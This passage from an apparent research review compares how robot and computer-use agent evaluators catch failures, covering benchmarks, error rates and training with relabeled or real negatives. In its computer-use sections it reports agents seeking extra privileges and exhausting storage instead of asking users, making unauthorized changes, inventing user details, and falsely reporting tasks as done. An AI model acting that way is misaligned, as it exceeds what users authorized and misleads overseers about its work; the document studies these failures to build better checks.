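The filtering test is also easy to do well on. Because 47% of the attempts are complete, keeping only the top tenth discards about four fifths of the successes, so an evaluator only has to recognize a few clear ones. Across the whole ranking, RoboReward's agreement with the true degree of completion was 0.314, compared with 0.695 for GPT-6.1 Sol, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. RoboReward may therefore be good enough for choosing training examples, but a policy that needs feedback during an attempt would get almost none about its setbacks.

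Liang and colleagues ran a more demanding test of final scores on 34 failed attempts from the suites on missing effects and wrong objects or destinations. They counted how many scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder (another specialized evaluator), 9% for Robometer, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. VLAC-Cut had trained on recordings with real failures and recoveries and was the best single-camera specialist at noticing falls, but this training was evidently not enough to make its final scores reliable.

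### What the camera leaves out

More than a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K (402 of 1,117) show too little to judge the task fully. Liang and colleagues compared these insufficient views with sufficient views of the same attempts, and 24 of 26 evaluators judged the direction of progress less accurately from the insufficient ones.

None of the evaluators had a "cannot tell" option. In 22 videos, the camera showed no evidence about the task. Six of the seven general-purpose models still labeled between 55% and 99% of the comparisons between successive images from these videos as progress. The test required them to choose between progress and regress, so the high figures partly reflect its format.

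More cameras helped the evaluators that could combine them. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine, which takes images from three cameras, improved when they received three real views instead of copies of one. The extra views showed what the first camera missed, so part of what looks like poor judgment is due to missing evidence. Changing the negatives used in training can't supply evidence that the cameras don't capture, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

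### Side effects

A robot can also do harm while completing its task. *RedVLA* (2026), which looks for dangerous behavior in robot policies, describes an arm that knocked over a wine bottle while carrying a bowl to a plate. If the bowl reaches the plate, the attempt fulfils the instruction, so even an evaluator that had learned to compare instructions with outcomes perfectly would accept it.

Relabeling therefore can't teach an evaluator to catch such side effects unless the instructions mention the harm to avoid. It could even teach the evaluator to accept side effects, for example if a demonstration counts as a success although the robot tips over a glass.

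Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, measure the problem with 80 tasks in simulated homes and offices. They set G to 1 if the robot completed the task and C to 1 if it had a harmful collision. Their *hard success rate* over N attempts is

(1/N) Σ G(1 − C)

If a robot completes seven attempts out of ten but has a harmful collision in two of those seven, its ordinary success rate is 0.7 and its hard success rate is 0.5. A collision counts as harmful if an object that isn't part of the task moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with a force above 10 newtons. Counting every contact would penalize harmless touches, some of which a task may require.

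Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure the severity of harm instead. Every object in their simulation, and the robot itself, has a "health" that starts at 100 and falls with damage from force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, the damage at each moment is

d = Λ max(ε − E, 0)

Here ε is the load on the object, E is the load it can bear, and Λ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that point. A fragile object has a low E and a high Λ.

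A robot can restore the task state but not lost health. If it drops a pepper, it can pick the pepper up and still get full marks, but putting a cracked glass back doesn't undo the damage. An evaluator that sees only the final scene may miss the crack. The simulators calculate forces and damage directly, while an evaluator watching a real robot usually has to infer them from video.

### Agreement with human rankings

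Tian and colleagues compared evaluators with people on 723 tasks from RoboArena. Each task had two to six rollouts from similar starting conditions, and a person scored each rollout from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues ranked the rollouts by the sum of an evaluator's scores over all frames. They then measured the share of rollout pairs that the evaluator put in the same order as the person, leaving out pairs with equal human scores. Guessing would give a share of 0.50.

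They tested three kinds of evaluator. The first was their retrained version of ReWiND. The second, GVL, uses a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to score the frames of a video in shuffled order. The third, Robo-Dopamine, is a vision-language model trained to estimate progress.

On pick-and-place tasks, the three agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting or pouring objects, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

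Two videos show failures that the evaluators overlooked. In the first, the instruction told a two-armed robot to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three evaluators gave high scores. The instruction explicitly ruled out this side effect, so checking the video against the instruction should have caught it. In the second, the robot spilled nuts beside the plate, but GVL's and ReWiND's scores kept rising.

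Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of real bad behavior in the training data. They argue that each evaluator relies on a substitute: altered successes for ReWiND, general knowledge from pretraining for GVL, and rule-based progress labels for Robo-Dopamine. But synthetic negatives can't be the only cause, because GVL, which has no robot training of its own, also declined.

Other features of the comparison could have contributed. A slow attempt that stays near the goal can get a higher total than a quick success because it has more frames. Complex tasks may also be harder for people to rank consistently, and scores from one person can't show how often two people would agree. There is also less data on hard tasks, with 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks.

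### Adding real failures

To test whether bad examples help, Tian and colleagues gave GVL information about failures in its prompt, without retraining the model. They did this in three stages:

1. A language model summarized what RoboArena's human evaluators had said about failures on the same task, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it.
2. The prompt also included images from real videos of those failures.
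3. The prompt also included a score for each moment of a failed attempt.

The written descriptions made little difference. Adding real images improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where failures tend to be obvious, but not on tool use, where they are subtler. Adding the scores improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. In one video the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL lowered its score sharply at that moment only when it had been given scored examples.

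Nobody had labeled those failures moment by moment, so Tian and colleagues had GVL produce the scores itself. They sampled its scores ten times for a pair of rollouts and kept a set whose totals ranked the two the same way a person had. They then used the worse rollout's scores as the example. The only human judgment this adds is which rollout was better, but it helped more than the images alone.

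These gains don't show that genuine failures work better than synthetic ones, because no version of the prompt contained synthetic failures. The examples in the prompt also came from the same tasks as the test. Tian and colleagues don't describe excluding these rollouts from the evaluation, so some of the gain may come from testing on attempts already shown in the prompt.

Training on failures gives similar evidence. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to decide which of two images shows more progress. Some training pairs showed an earlier and a later moment of one successful attempt. Others showed a success and a failure by the same policy, at the same point in time and from the same starting conditions. This second kind of pair can isolate small errors, such as a gripper a millimeter out of place.

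On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the model trained on both kinds of pair was right 93.6% of the time, while a version trained only on successes was right 88.6% of the time. The gap was wider on pairs that contained a failure, where the success-only model's accuracy dropped by 26%. On eight real-robot tasks with new starting conditions, the full method reached 90.0%, compared with 55.4% for Gemini 3 without extra training.

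Sudhakar and colleagues label the successful image as better at every moment, even near the start, when the two attempts may look almost identical. Some labels therefore reflect how the attempts later turn out, not anything visible in the images. The result is good evidence that training on successes alone is not enough, but again there was no comparison with rule-based failures.

### Other explanations for the errors

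Tian and colleagues argue that evaluators need more examples of bad robot behavior. One objection they consider is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents and mistakes in pretraining. They reply that these examples seldom show which robot behaviors a person would penalize. The small effect of written failure descriptions fits this reply, since GPT-5 presumably understood the words but could not reliably connect them to the video.

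Another proposal is to replace learned evaluators with explicit rules that a program can check, such as "the lid must never touch the bowl". Tian and colleagues note that such rules have been hard to write for the full variety of real tasks, and they expect rules and learned evaluators to complement each other.

The errors might also arise because an evaluator has only images, while the quality of an attempt can depend on force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge these attempts accurately without feeling the forces themselves. But RoboArena's evaluators run the robots at their own sites and may see and hear things that the cameras miss, which weakens this reply. Robo-Dopamine benefited from extra cameras, which also suggests that missing evidence explains some errors. Missing evidence doesn't explain the error with the spilled nuts, which were visible in the video.

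The last objection is that collecting failures is costly and sometimes dangerous, so developers should improve estimates of uncertainty instead. An evaluator with reliable estimates could refer uncertain cases to a person. Tian and colleagues reply that successes alone can't show how often an evaluator accepts failures. A developer could set a threshold so that the evaluator accepts 95% of known successes, but would still need failed attempts to find out whether it accepts 5% of failures or 50%.

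## How computer-use agents fail in real rollouts

When a computer-use agent fails, the screen may look the same as after a success, whereas a robot's failure, such as dropping a pepper, is usually visible to a camera. A document shows the edited text whether or not the agent saved it, and some operations fail without a warning. The decisive evidence may be one field in a long form, a file on disk or a number in the agent's last message.

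*VeriCUA* sorts this evidence into two classes. *Attested* evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a screenshot taken after an action or the contents of a file. *Asserted* evidence is a record of what the agent intended or reported, including any claim that it has finished. Assertions can guide the search for evidence, but only attested evidence can establish that the agent met a requirement.

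### Incomplete, harmful and convincingly wrong

Computer-use agents can come very close to completing a task and still fail. If an agent fills in four of five form fields correctly, the form may still be useless if the fifth is the delivery address. Some agents stop one step short. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and said it had found it, but did not buy it.

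Side effects are harder to define for software than for robots, because an ordinary change can be harmful if the user didn't want it. An agent might update the right customer record but also delete another. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this collateral damage, meaning changes an agent makes during ordinary work that the user didn't authorize. A test for collateral damage must specify which objects and fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. What the user authorized can depend on the state of the system as well as the wording of the instruction. "Cancel my meeting with Ana" authorizes one deletion if the calendar has one such meeting, but it is ambiguous if there are two.

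*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, found harmful side effects in runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one case, the agent used up all the machine's storage to continue the task, which could have crashed the system. Agents that got stuck also tried to gain extra privileges instead of asking the user for help.

A *convincing wrong result* is a confident answer that the evidence doesn't support. The agent may have read the wrong page or misread the right one. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. Another agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly but chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results.

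Some agents also invent information about the user, such as a detail a form requires. *Fara-1.5* checks for this separately because its correctness and efficiency checks don't catch it.

### Expert labels and early judges

Experts in Lù and colleagues' study judged whether the agent in each trajectory achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress. Model judges then answered the same questions. The table shows results for two of these judges, both given a text description of the final page. The shares in the second column and the balanced accuracies are calculated from the published precision and recall on the 1,106 test trajectories.

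| Question | Experts answered yes | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o balanced accuracy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 27% | 70% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Side effects | 7% | 8% | 92% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 53% | 80% | 97% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The judges recognized loops well but were little better than chance on side effects. GPT-4o found 66 of the 72 trajectories with side effects, but only because it flagged about 860 of all 1,106 trajectories. Claude flagged about 180 and missed two thirds of the real cases. The question's wording may have contributed, since almost any stray click "could" have a side effect. Lù and colleagues measured agreement between two experts only on the success question (89.3%), so the side-effect labels may also be unreliable.

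When the group examined GPT-4o's errors on success, it found four common causes:

- The agent misunderstood the screen. Asked for the item in the second row and second column, it opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one. The judge believed the description.
- The agent's reasoning was misleading. After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, it stated that it had succeeded.
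- The judge overlooked a detail of the instruction, as with the cereal that the agent never bought.
- The judge misunderstood an action. The agent had found a travel time but reported the task as impossible, and the judge still accepted the attempt.

Relabeling could help teach evaluators to catch failures from the third cause. A recording of an agent that correctly adds cereal to a cart becomes a useful negative when the new instruction is to buy the cereal. The first two causes involve an agent that is wrong about its own work, and a successful recording doesn't contain that kind of error.

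These scores and the failures behind them are now out of date. According to Rosset and colleagues, 707 of the study's 1,302 trajectories exceeded their step budget, and the experts judged 94% of those to be failures. Most of the failures were therefore easy to recognize. The labels for finished trajectories are less certain. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 that the experts had accepted, they rejected 8. In one of these, the task specified an item shown in a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened one with a mobile screenshot. Stricter guidelines may explain part of this disagreement.

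### How often newer judges accept failures

*OSReward* tested 27 judges on newer and more varied attempts. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, and kept about 800 after checking each other's work. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted them. An automatic filter removed runs with severe technical problems, such as persistent anti-bot blocks, so that the remaining failures would be the agents' fault.

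Three people labeled each remaining run independently. They agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers decided or discarded the others. The annotators marked an attempt as failed if the agent hadn't obtained or verified its answer through the environment, even if the answer was correct.

The final benchmark has 440 successes and 579 failures. A subset called OSReward-Hard contains 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of these are failures. The table gives the error rates of several judges, with the project's own trained judge in the last row.

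| Judge | Failures accepted, full set | Successes rejected, full set | Failures accepted, hard set | Successes rejected, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 34% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 3% | 56% | 14% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 1% | 86% | 2% | 0.56 |
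| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14% | 13% | 42% | 34% | 0.62 |

Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which made up about two thirds of all errors. Overall, judges accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes; for the strongest judges, it was about twice as often.

The agent's own text had a large influence on these verdicts. By default, a judge received the last five screenshots along with the agent's actions and reasoning at every step. Giving it different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. This influence fits the project's explanation that a confident closing claim can mislead a judge, but the drop in accuracy shows that the text was useful evidence overall.

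In one of the project's example cases, the agent never ran the required command, `git status`, but its account of its work made the attempt look complete. In another, a plausible spreadsheet formula returned zero although the source data were visibly nonzero. A judge could have caught both errors by checking the result on the screen.

Long attempts are harder to check because the last few screenshots may not show the decisive step. On a separate desktop benchmark, OSWorld, eight judges accepted 37% of failed attempts longer than 16 steps, compared with 20% of shorter ones.

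### Collecting genuine failures at scale

Labeling the benchmark took about 800 hours of human work, too much to repeat for a training set a hundred times as large. *OSReward* therefore used model judges to label its training corpus, OS-Shepherd-100K. Agents from five model families produced attempts under different action formats and step limits, and the project added recordings from open collections. To vary the level of skill in the phone data, the project had a strong model and a much weaker one attempt the same instructions, which produced about 1,000 attempts that looked successful but weren't.

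Several strong judges then scored each attempt, with varying numbers of screenshots. An attempt stayed in the dataset only if the judges agreed almost unanimously and none of the strongest dissented. About 85% of the attempts passed this filter. The main training set has 96,600 examples from about 70,000 attempts, and 41% of the examples are failures.

This filter admits a failure to the corpus as a success if it deceives all the judges, and drops it if they disagree. *OSReward* found that strong judges tend to make mistakes on the same difficult attempts. On the human-labeled benchmark, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict 99% of the time, which suggests that errors shared by every judge are rare. But the corpus probably still contains too few of the most deceptive failures.

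Models wrote some of the instructions by working backwards from what an agent had already done. In the Windows collection, a model received two or three consecutive steps from a recording and wrote new instructions based only on those steps. The project then removed near-duplicates and had agents attempt the remaining new instructions from the beginning. This reverse synthesis produced about a quarter of the desktop training instructions and a tenth of the web instructions.

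The procedure resembles relabeling, but an agent attempts the new instruction in a separate run, so any failure is genuine. Starting from recorded steps also makes it likely that the task is possible in that environment. But the instructions describe situations that agents have already reached, so they may omit tasks in which agents get lost early.

In *Co-Evolving Agents*, Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) train a second agent to fail narrowly. It learns from pairs of failed attempts to prefer the one with the higher score, so its own failures come closer to success. Jung and colleagues use these failures to train the main agent, not an evaluator. The method also needs an environment that already gives reliable partial scores, which developers of evaluators often lack.

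### What training on them changed

*OSReward* first trained a model to imitate the verdicts and reasoning in the corpus. A second stage used reinforcement learning to target the remaining false successes. The project selected about 3,100 attempts for this stage, mostly failures that the model accepted when it gave its most likely answer but sometimes rejected when it answered with some randomness. The model produced eight answers for each attempt, and training made those with higher rewards more likely. A correct verdict in the required format received a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in that format received 0.1, and anything else received 0. Accuracy on a held-out portion of these attempts rose from about 70% to 77%.

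That gain is hard to interpret because most of the examples in the set are failures, so a model that became stricter about everything would also improve. *OSReward* reports that this is roughly what happened. The second stage barely changed the model's overall ability to separate successes from failures, but the model rejected more failures and accepted fewer successes. A stricter threshold on the first model's confidence might have had much the same effect.

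The two training stages together improved the judges' ability to tell successes from failures. OS-Shepherd-9B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on the full benchmark and 0.62 on the hard set, compared with 0.79 and 0.56 for its base model, Qwen3.5-9B. A larger version gained less on the hard set, from 0.60 to 0.64. On three outside benchmarks, the trained judges caught more failures where the base models had been lenient, but their balanced accuracy stayed roughly the same.

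Even a large collection of genuine failures therefore changed how strict the judges were more than how well they told failures from successes. The experiment included no judges trained on relabeled negatives, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

### Looking for better evidence

Other projects improved verdicts without training on any negatives. Rosset and colleagues built a verifier that first writes a list of requirements from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. A separate pass checks for side effects, because a list written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do. In one case, the user wanted only to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent added the part to the cart.

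On one set of human-labeled attempts, the verifier accepted 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes. An older web judge using the same language model did worse on both measures, accepting 10% of failures and rejecting 44% of successes. On a second set, the verifier accepted 8% of failures, compared with 28% for the older judge, but it also rejected 31% of successes, compared with 18%. Its lower rate of accepted failures on that set therefore came partly from being stricter.

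*VeriCUA* inspects the machine after the agent has finished. It can open files and query databases, then abstain if the evidence is inconclusive. The next table compares it with a judge that calls the same language model only once. Abstentions count as rejections.

| Environment | Failures accepted, single call | Failures accepted, *VeriCUA* | Successes accepted, single call | Successes accepted, *VeriCUA* |
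|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15% | 8% | 70% | 88% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 28% | 14% | 75% | 71% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 25% | 5% | 60% | 60% |

On ScienceBoard, the share of accepted failures fell by four fifths with no loss of successes. Across all three environments, *VeriCUA* rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. The comparison may somewhat favor *VeriCUA*, because the reference labels come from programs that also inspect the machine's state. On AndroidWorld, the verifier could read every data store the labeling program could.

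The advantage was smaller when *VeriCUA* had only a recording. On OSReward-Hard, its balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the single-call judge. A stronger language model raised *VeriCUA*'s score to 0.69, about the same as a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the online gain therefore probably came from evidence that recordings lack. Training on better negatives cannot help an evaluator tell whether a file was saved if no screenshot shows it.

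### The agent's words in a relabeled recording

Relabeling also creates a problem in computer-use recordings that it doesn't create in robot videos, because the agent's written reasoning still refers to the original instruction. If a run that booked the 9:00 train is relabeled "book the 11:00 train", the agent still writes that it needs the 9:00 train and reports booking it. An evaluator can reject this pair by comparing the new instruction with what the agent wrote, without looking at the screenshots.

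In a genuine failure, the agent's account often matches the instruction. The agent that opened the wrong item in the grid described it as the one in the second row and second column, which matched the instruction. An evaluator that had learned to compare the instruction with the agent's account would accept this attempt. Relabeled negatives could therefore make evaluators rely more on the agent's account, which already causes false successes. No experiment has shown this directly, but this comparison would give the correct label for every relabeled pair of this type.

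Developers could remove the reasoning and keep the actions. In *OSReward*'s tests, this lowered existing judges' accuracy by only 1.8 points. They could also have a language model rewrite the reasoning to match the new instruction, so that the agent appears to believe it has booked the 11:00 train. The result would look much more like a genuine false report, though it would combine relabeling with rule-based corruption.

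### Which sources can produce which failures

Relabeling can make a recorded change unwanted, though it cannot add harm that the recording lacks. Suppose an agent correctly compares two prices and puts the cheaper part in the cart. If the new instruction asks only for the comparison, adding the part to the cart becomes a side effect, as in Rosset and colleagues' example. An evaluator that checks only whether the agent met the request should accept the relabeled recording, while one that also checks for side effects should reject it.

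The table covers robots and computers together.

| Kind of failure | Relabeling | Rule-based corruption | Real rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or record | Yes. The new instruction names something the agent did not choose. | Yes. A simulator can send the arm to another object, and a program can substitute steps from another task. | Yes. Agents misread instructions and scenes. |
| Partial completion | Yes. The new instruction adds a requirement that the recording does not meet. | Yes. Cutting removes the final steps. | Yes. Agents overlook requirements or stop early. |
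| Control error, such as a missed grasp or click | No. The recorded movements worked. | Yes, if a program can run altered movements or clicks again. | Yes. Policies are imprecise. |
| Action without its effect, such as a dry plant or an edit that did not save | No. The recorded actions had their intended effects. | Sometimes. A program can disable saving and run the task again, but a dry plant needs a simulator that models water. | Yes. The world does not always respond as the agent expects. |
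| Achievement later lost | Rarely. The recording must undo something itself, as when a robot opens and then closes a drawer. | Partly. Rewinding shows a return to an earlier state, but no accident. | Yes. Later actions can disturb earlier results. |
| Side effect | Partly. A narrower instruction can make a recorded change unwanted, but cannot add a broken glass. | Yes, if a program can insert a harmful action and run the result. | Yes. Agents take risks and unnecessary steps. |
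| Convincing wrong result (mainly computers) | Partly. The answer becomes wrong, but the agent's reasoning still fits the old question. | Yes. A program can change a number in the final message. | Yes. The agent's reasoning often supports its error. |

A relabeled recording can end in the same state as a genuine failure in which the agent acted on the wrong object or completed only part of the task. The main difference is how often each error occurs. A model that writes new instructions may vary every form field equally often, while real agents may fail mostly on the last step or on one confusing menu. Developers could reduce this difference by counting real errors and choosing new instructions that match their frequencies.

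Relabeled negatives differ in kind from real rollouts that fail through control errors, missing effects or accidental harm. Rule-based corruption can produce many of these failures when it runs the altered actions again, but it still leaves out the agent's response to its own mistake. Relabeled negatives also differ in kind from real rollouts with convincing wrong results when the evaluator reads the agent's reasoning, even if the final screens are identical.

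## Tests of evaluators trained on changed instructions against real failures

An evaluator trained on relabeled negatives might still catch a missed grasp, even though those negatives never show one. Researchers have tested two such evaluators on failures that relabeling can't produce. I-FailSense is the cleaner case because Grislain and colleagues trained it only on relabeled pairs from the CALVIN simulator. RoboReward, from Lee and colleagues, is larger and was trained on real video, but its training set also contained cut videos and genuine failures.

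### I-FailSense on missed grasps

I-FailSense was right on 91% of relabeled pairs like those it trained on with one camera, and on 88% with two. The published rates are consistent with a test of 203 pairs in which the two-camera version correctly accepted 98 of 106 successes and wrongly accepted 16 of 97 failures.

Grislain and colleagues then tested I-FailSense on the kind of simulated failure that Duan and colleagues had used to train AHA. AHA's data weren't public, so they used the same method to make 400 failures. About 85% of these were control errors, such as a knife slipping out of the gripper, and in the rest the robot handled the wrong object. I-FailSense flagged 89% of the 400. Even if it caught every wrong-object case, it must have flagged at least 87% of the control errors, although it had never trained on one. Its base model, PaliGemma 2, flagged fewer than half of the failures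 without further training, and GPT-4o flagged about half.

Grislain and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to check a video against its instruction carries over to control errors. They also point out that AHA, which was trained on such errors, reached only 70%. But that figure matches the one in AHA's original paper, so it apparently comes from that paper's test set, not the 400 new failures.

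The bigger problem is that the test contains no successes, so an evaluator that rejected every video would score 100%. Adding successes would have been easy, because the recipe starts from scripted successes. I-FailSense's balanced accuracy would be 0.91 if it accepted 92% of the added successes, as it did in CALVIN, but 0.60 if it accepted only 32%, as it did on real video.

### What it rejects on real video

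The 32% comes from the test on real DROID video, with 138 true pairs and 138 relabeled ones. Grislain and colleagues report that the two-camera version trained only in simulation had a recall (the share of true pairs accepted) of 0.319 and a precision of 0.80. The evaluator therefore accepted 44 true pairs (0.319 × 138) and 55 pairs in total (44 / 0.80), so 11 of the pairs it accepted were relabeled.

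| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 44 | 94 |
| Relabeled pairs | 11 | 127 |

The accuracy is (44 + 127) / 276 = 0.62, which agrees with the published figure.

The same arithmetic works for the other evaluators in the test, all with two cameras:

| Evaluator | Successes accepted | Relabeled pairs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, untrained | 75% | 28% | 0.51 |
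| I-FailSense, trained in simulation | 32% | 92% | 0.62 |
| I-FailSense, final layers trained on real pairs | 70% | 79% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 60% | 91% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 21% | 95% | 0.58 |

If this test had contained only failures, GPT-4o would have come first and the simulation-trained I-FailSense second. The version trained on real pairs would have come fourth, even though it is much better than the simulation-trained one.

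Another possible explanation for the 89% is that I-FailSense rejects video that looks unlike CALVIN, whatever the robot does. This is an inference that no published result tests directly. The evaluator rejected 8% of successes in CALVIN but 68% of successes on real video, and the AHA-style failures also come from an unfamiliar environment, with new objects and camera positions. However, that environment is simulated, so it resembles CALVIN more than a real kitchen does. An evaluator that is strict on one test may also be less strict on another. GPT-4o rejected 95% of the relabeled DROID pairs but only about half of the AHA-style failures.

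### FailBench

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a later benchmark, tests I-FailSense and RoboReward on both successes and failures. It contains 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, 2,197 attempts in total, from 14 public sources, 12 of which recorded real robots. The labels come from the publishers of each source. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally while a policy or a person steering the robot was attempting the task. In the rest, someone staged the mistake or constructed the failure afterwards.

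Of the 13 evaluators tested on the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, averaging 0.77 over the 13 sources that contain both outcomes. RoboReward-8B averaged 0.62, and the CALVIN-trained version of I-FailSense averaged 0.50.

The next table groups the published scores by how the failures arose and pairs three specialized evaluators with the general-purpose models they started from. Guardian is Pacaud and colleagues' evaluator. One source whose origin is undocumented counts only toward the first column.

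| Evaluator | All 13 sources | Natural (8 sources) | Staged (2) | Constructed (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| I-FailSense | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| its base, PaliGemma 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| its base, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| its base, InternVL3-8B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

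Guardian is the clearest example of an evaluator that improved on its own kind of failure but got worse elsewhere. It scored 0.85, against its base model's 0.56, on a source of constructed failures from the same project as its training data. It also beat its base model on the project's other source, a set of natural failures. On the remaining eleven sources, it averaged 0.60, while its base model averaged 0.64.

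On FailBench, all five specialists that Navasardyan and colleagues could compare with their base models scored lower than those models, by 0.2 to 8.8 points. I-FailSense scored only 0.3 points lower, and both versions were at chance, so its training didn't help but did no measurable harm. RoboReward scored 5.7 points lower, which is harder to dismiss.

### Evaluators that nearly always answer "failure"

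Two of the other specialists, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, answered "failure" to almost everything. RoboFAC-7B's own paper reports 80.6% accuracy on real robots, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same source, RoboFAC-7B caught all 30 failures but accepted only 2 of the 30 successes. ViFailback's published test is even less balanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Answering "failure" every time would score 89.0% on it, one point below the published score for the untrained base model.

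One FailBench source contains no successes, only 30 scripted kitchen failures from the REFLECT collection. RoboFAC-7B flagged all of them, I-FailSense 73%, Gemini 3 Flash 40% and RoboReward none. I-FailSense looks far better than Gemini on this set, but on the balanced sources it could not tell successes from failures, and Gemini was the best of the 13 evaluators. The test on 400 AHA-style failures also has no successes.

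I-FailSense, however, rejected only around 60% of successes. This is a rough estimate from the overlap between evaluators' errors, which Navasardyan and colleagues report for each pair. Nearly all of RoboFAC-7B's errors are rejected successes, so the errors it shares with I-FailSense are mostly successes that both rejected. Since I-FailSense's balanced accuracy was 0.50, it must have rejected about the same share of failures.

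### Is FailBench a fair test of relabeling?

FailBench covers only *execution failures*, in which the robot attempts a suitable action but doesn't get the intended result. It leaves out *planning failures*, in which the robot chooses the wrong action. Competently carrying out the wrong instruction is closer to a planning failure, so FailBench mostly tests I-FailSense on failures unlike those it trained on. This mismatch is a fair defense of I-FailSense as a detector of misunderstood instructions, but not of the claim that such training carries over to control errors, which FailBench tests.

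A few of the benchmark's failures do involve the wrong object. They make up half the failures in one constructed source, where I-FailSense had its best score, 0.64. But its base model scored 0.58 there, and with 100 examples a gap of that size could be chance.

I-FailSense is also a weak representative of the method. It has only 3 billion parameters and was trained on data from a single simulator. Its base model scored at chance on FailBench, so the relabeled pairs had little existing skill to build on. Qwen3-VL-2B, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored only 0.53. The FailBench results also leave out the version whose final layers were trained on real pairs, which did better on DROID. A larger model trained on relabeled pairs from many real robots might do better.

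RoboReward is closer to that description, with 8 billion parameters and training video from many kinds of robot. It produces grades, whereas FailBench requires a yes-or-no verdict, so it could rank attempts well and still score poorly if the cutoff is in the wrong place. Its overlap with RoboFAC-7B implies that it rejected more than half of the successes, so a more lenient cutoff might have helped. Its final grades also filtered whole attempts well in Liang and colleagues' test, RRM-Bench-1K. But it accepted every REFLECT failure, which suggests that no single cutoff would suit all the sources.

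Navasardyan and colleagues also examined a sample of errors by hand, mostly from Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model that scored 0.75. The evaluators usually caught cases where a robot handled the wrong object or one of the wrong color. They usually missed physical errors, such as a gripper that closed on nothing, a grasp that slipped or an object released in the wrong place. No evaluator scored above 0.60 on one source of contact-heavy assembly tasks. The paper presents this division as an impression from the samples, not a measurement. If it is right, relabeled negatives train a strong general model to catch errors it can mostly catch already. Wrong destinations may be an exception, since Liang and colleagues also found that general-purpose models barely detect them.

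Gemma's written reasoning points to a different weakness. It often identified the uncertain detail but assumed success anyway. In one case, the reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its edge but left it unresolved, and Gemma accepted the attempt. Training on negatives of any kind could make such a model reject more attempts, but that alone wouldn't help it determine where the toy was. Without any training, cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts and making 160 correct ones wrong.

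### RoboReward without its synthetic negatives

FailBench tests finished evaluators, so it can't show which part of their training helped or hurt. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence by retraining the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward without some of the negatives. One of their benchmark's 23 subsets consists of 1,000 real-robot rollouts from RoboArena. The other 22 come from successful demonstrations, so every failure in them is a success that Lee and colleagues relabeled or cut short.

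The table gives the mean absolute error on the 1-to-5 scale, where lower is better. The column for the 22 demonstration subsets is partly calculated from the other two.

| Training data | Overall | 22 demonstration subsets | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.032 | 1.036 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 1.48 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabeled negatives | 1.075 | 1.09 | 0.813 |
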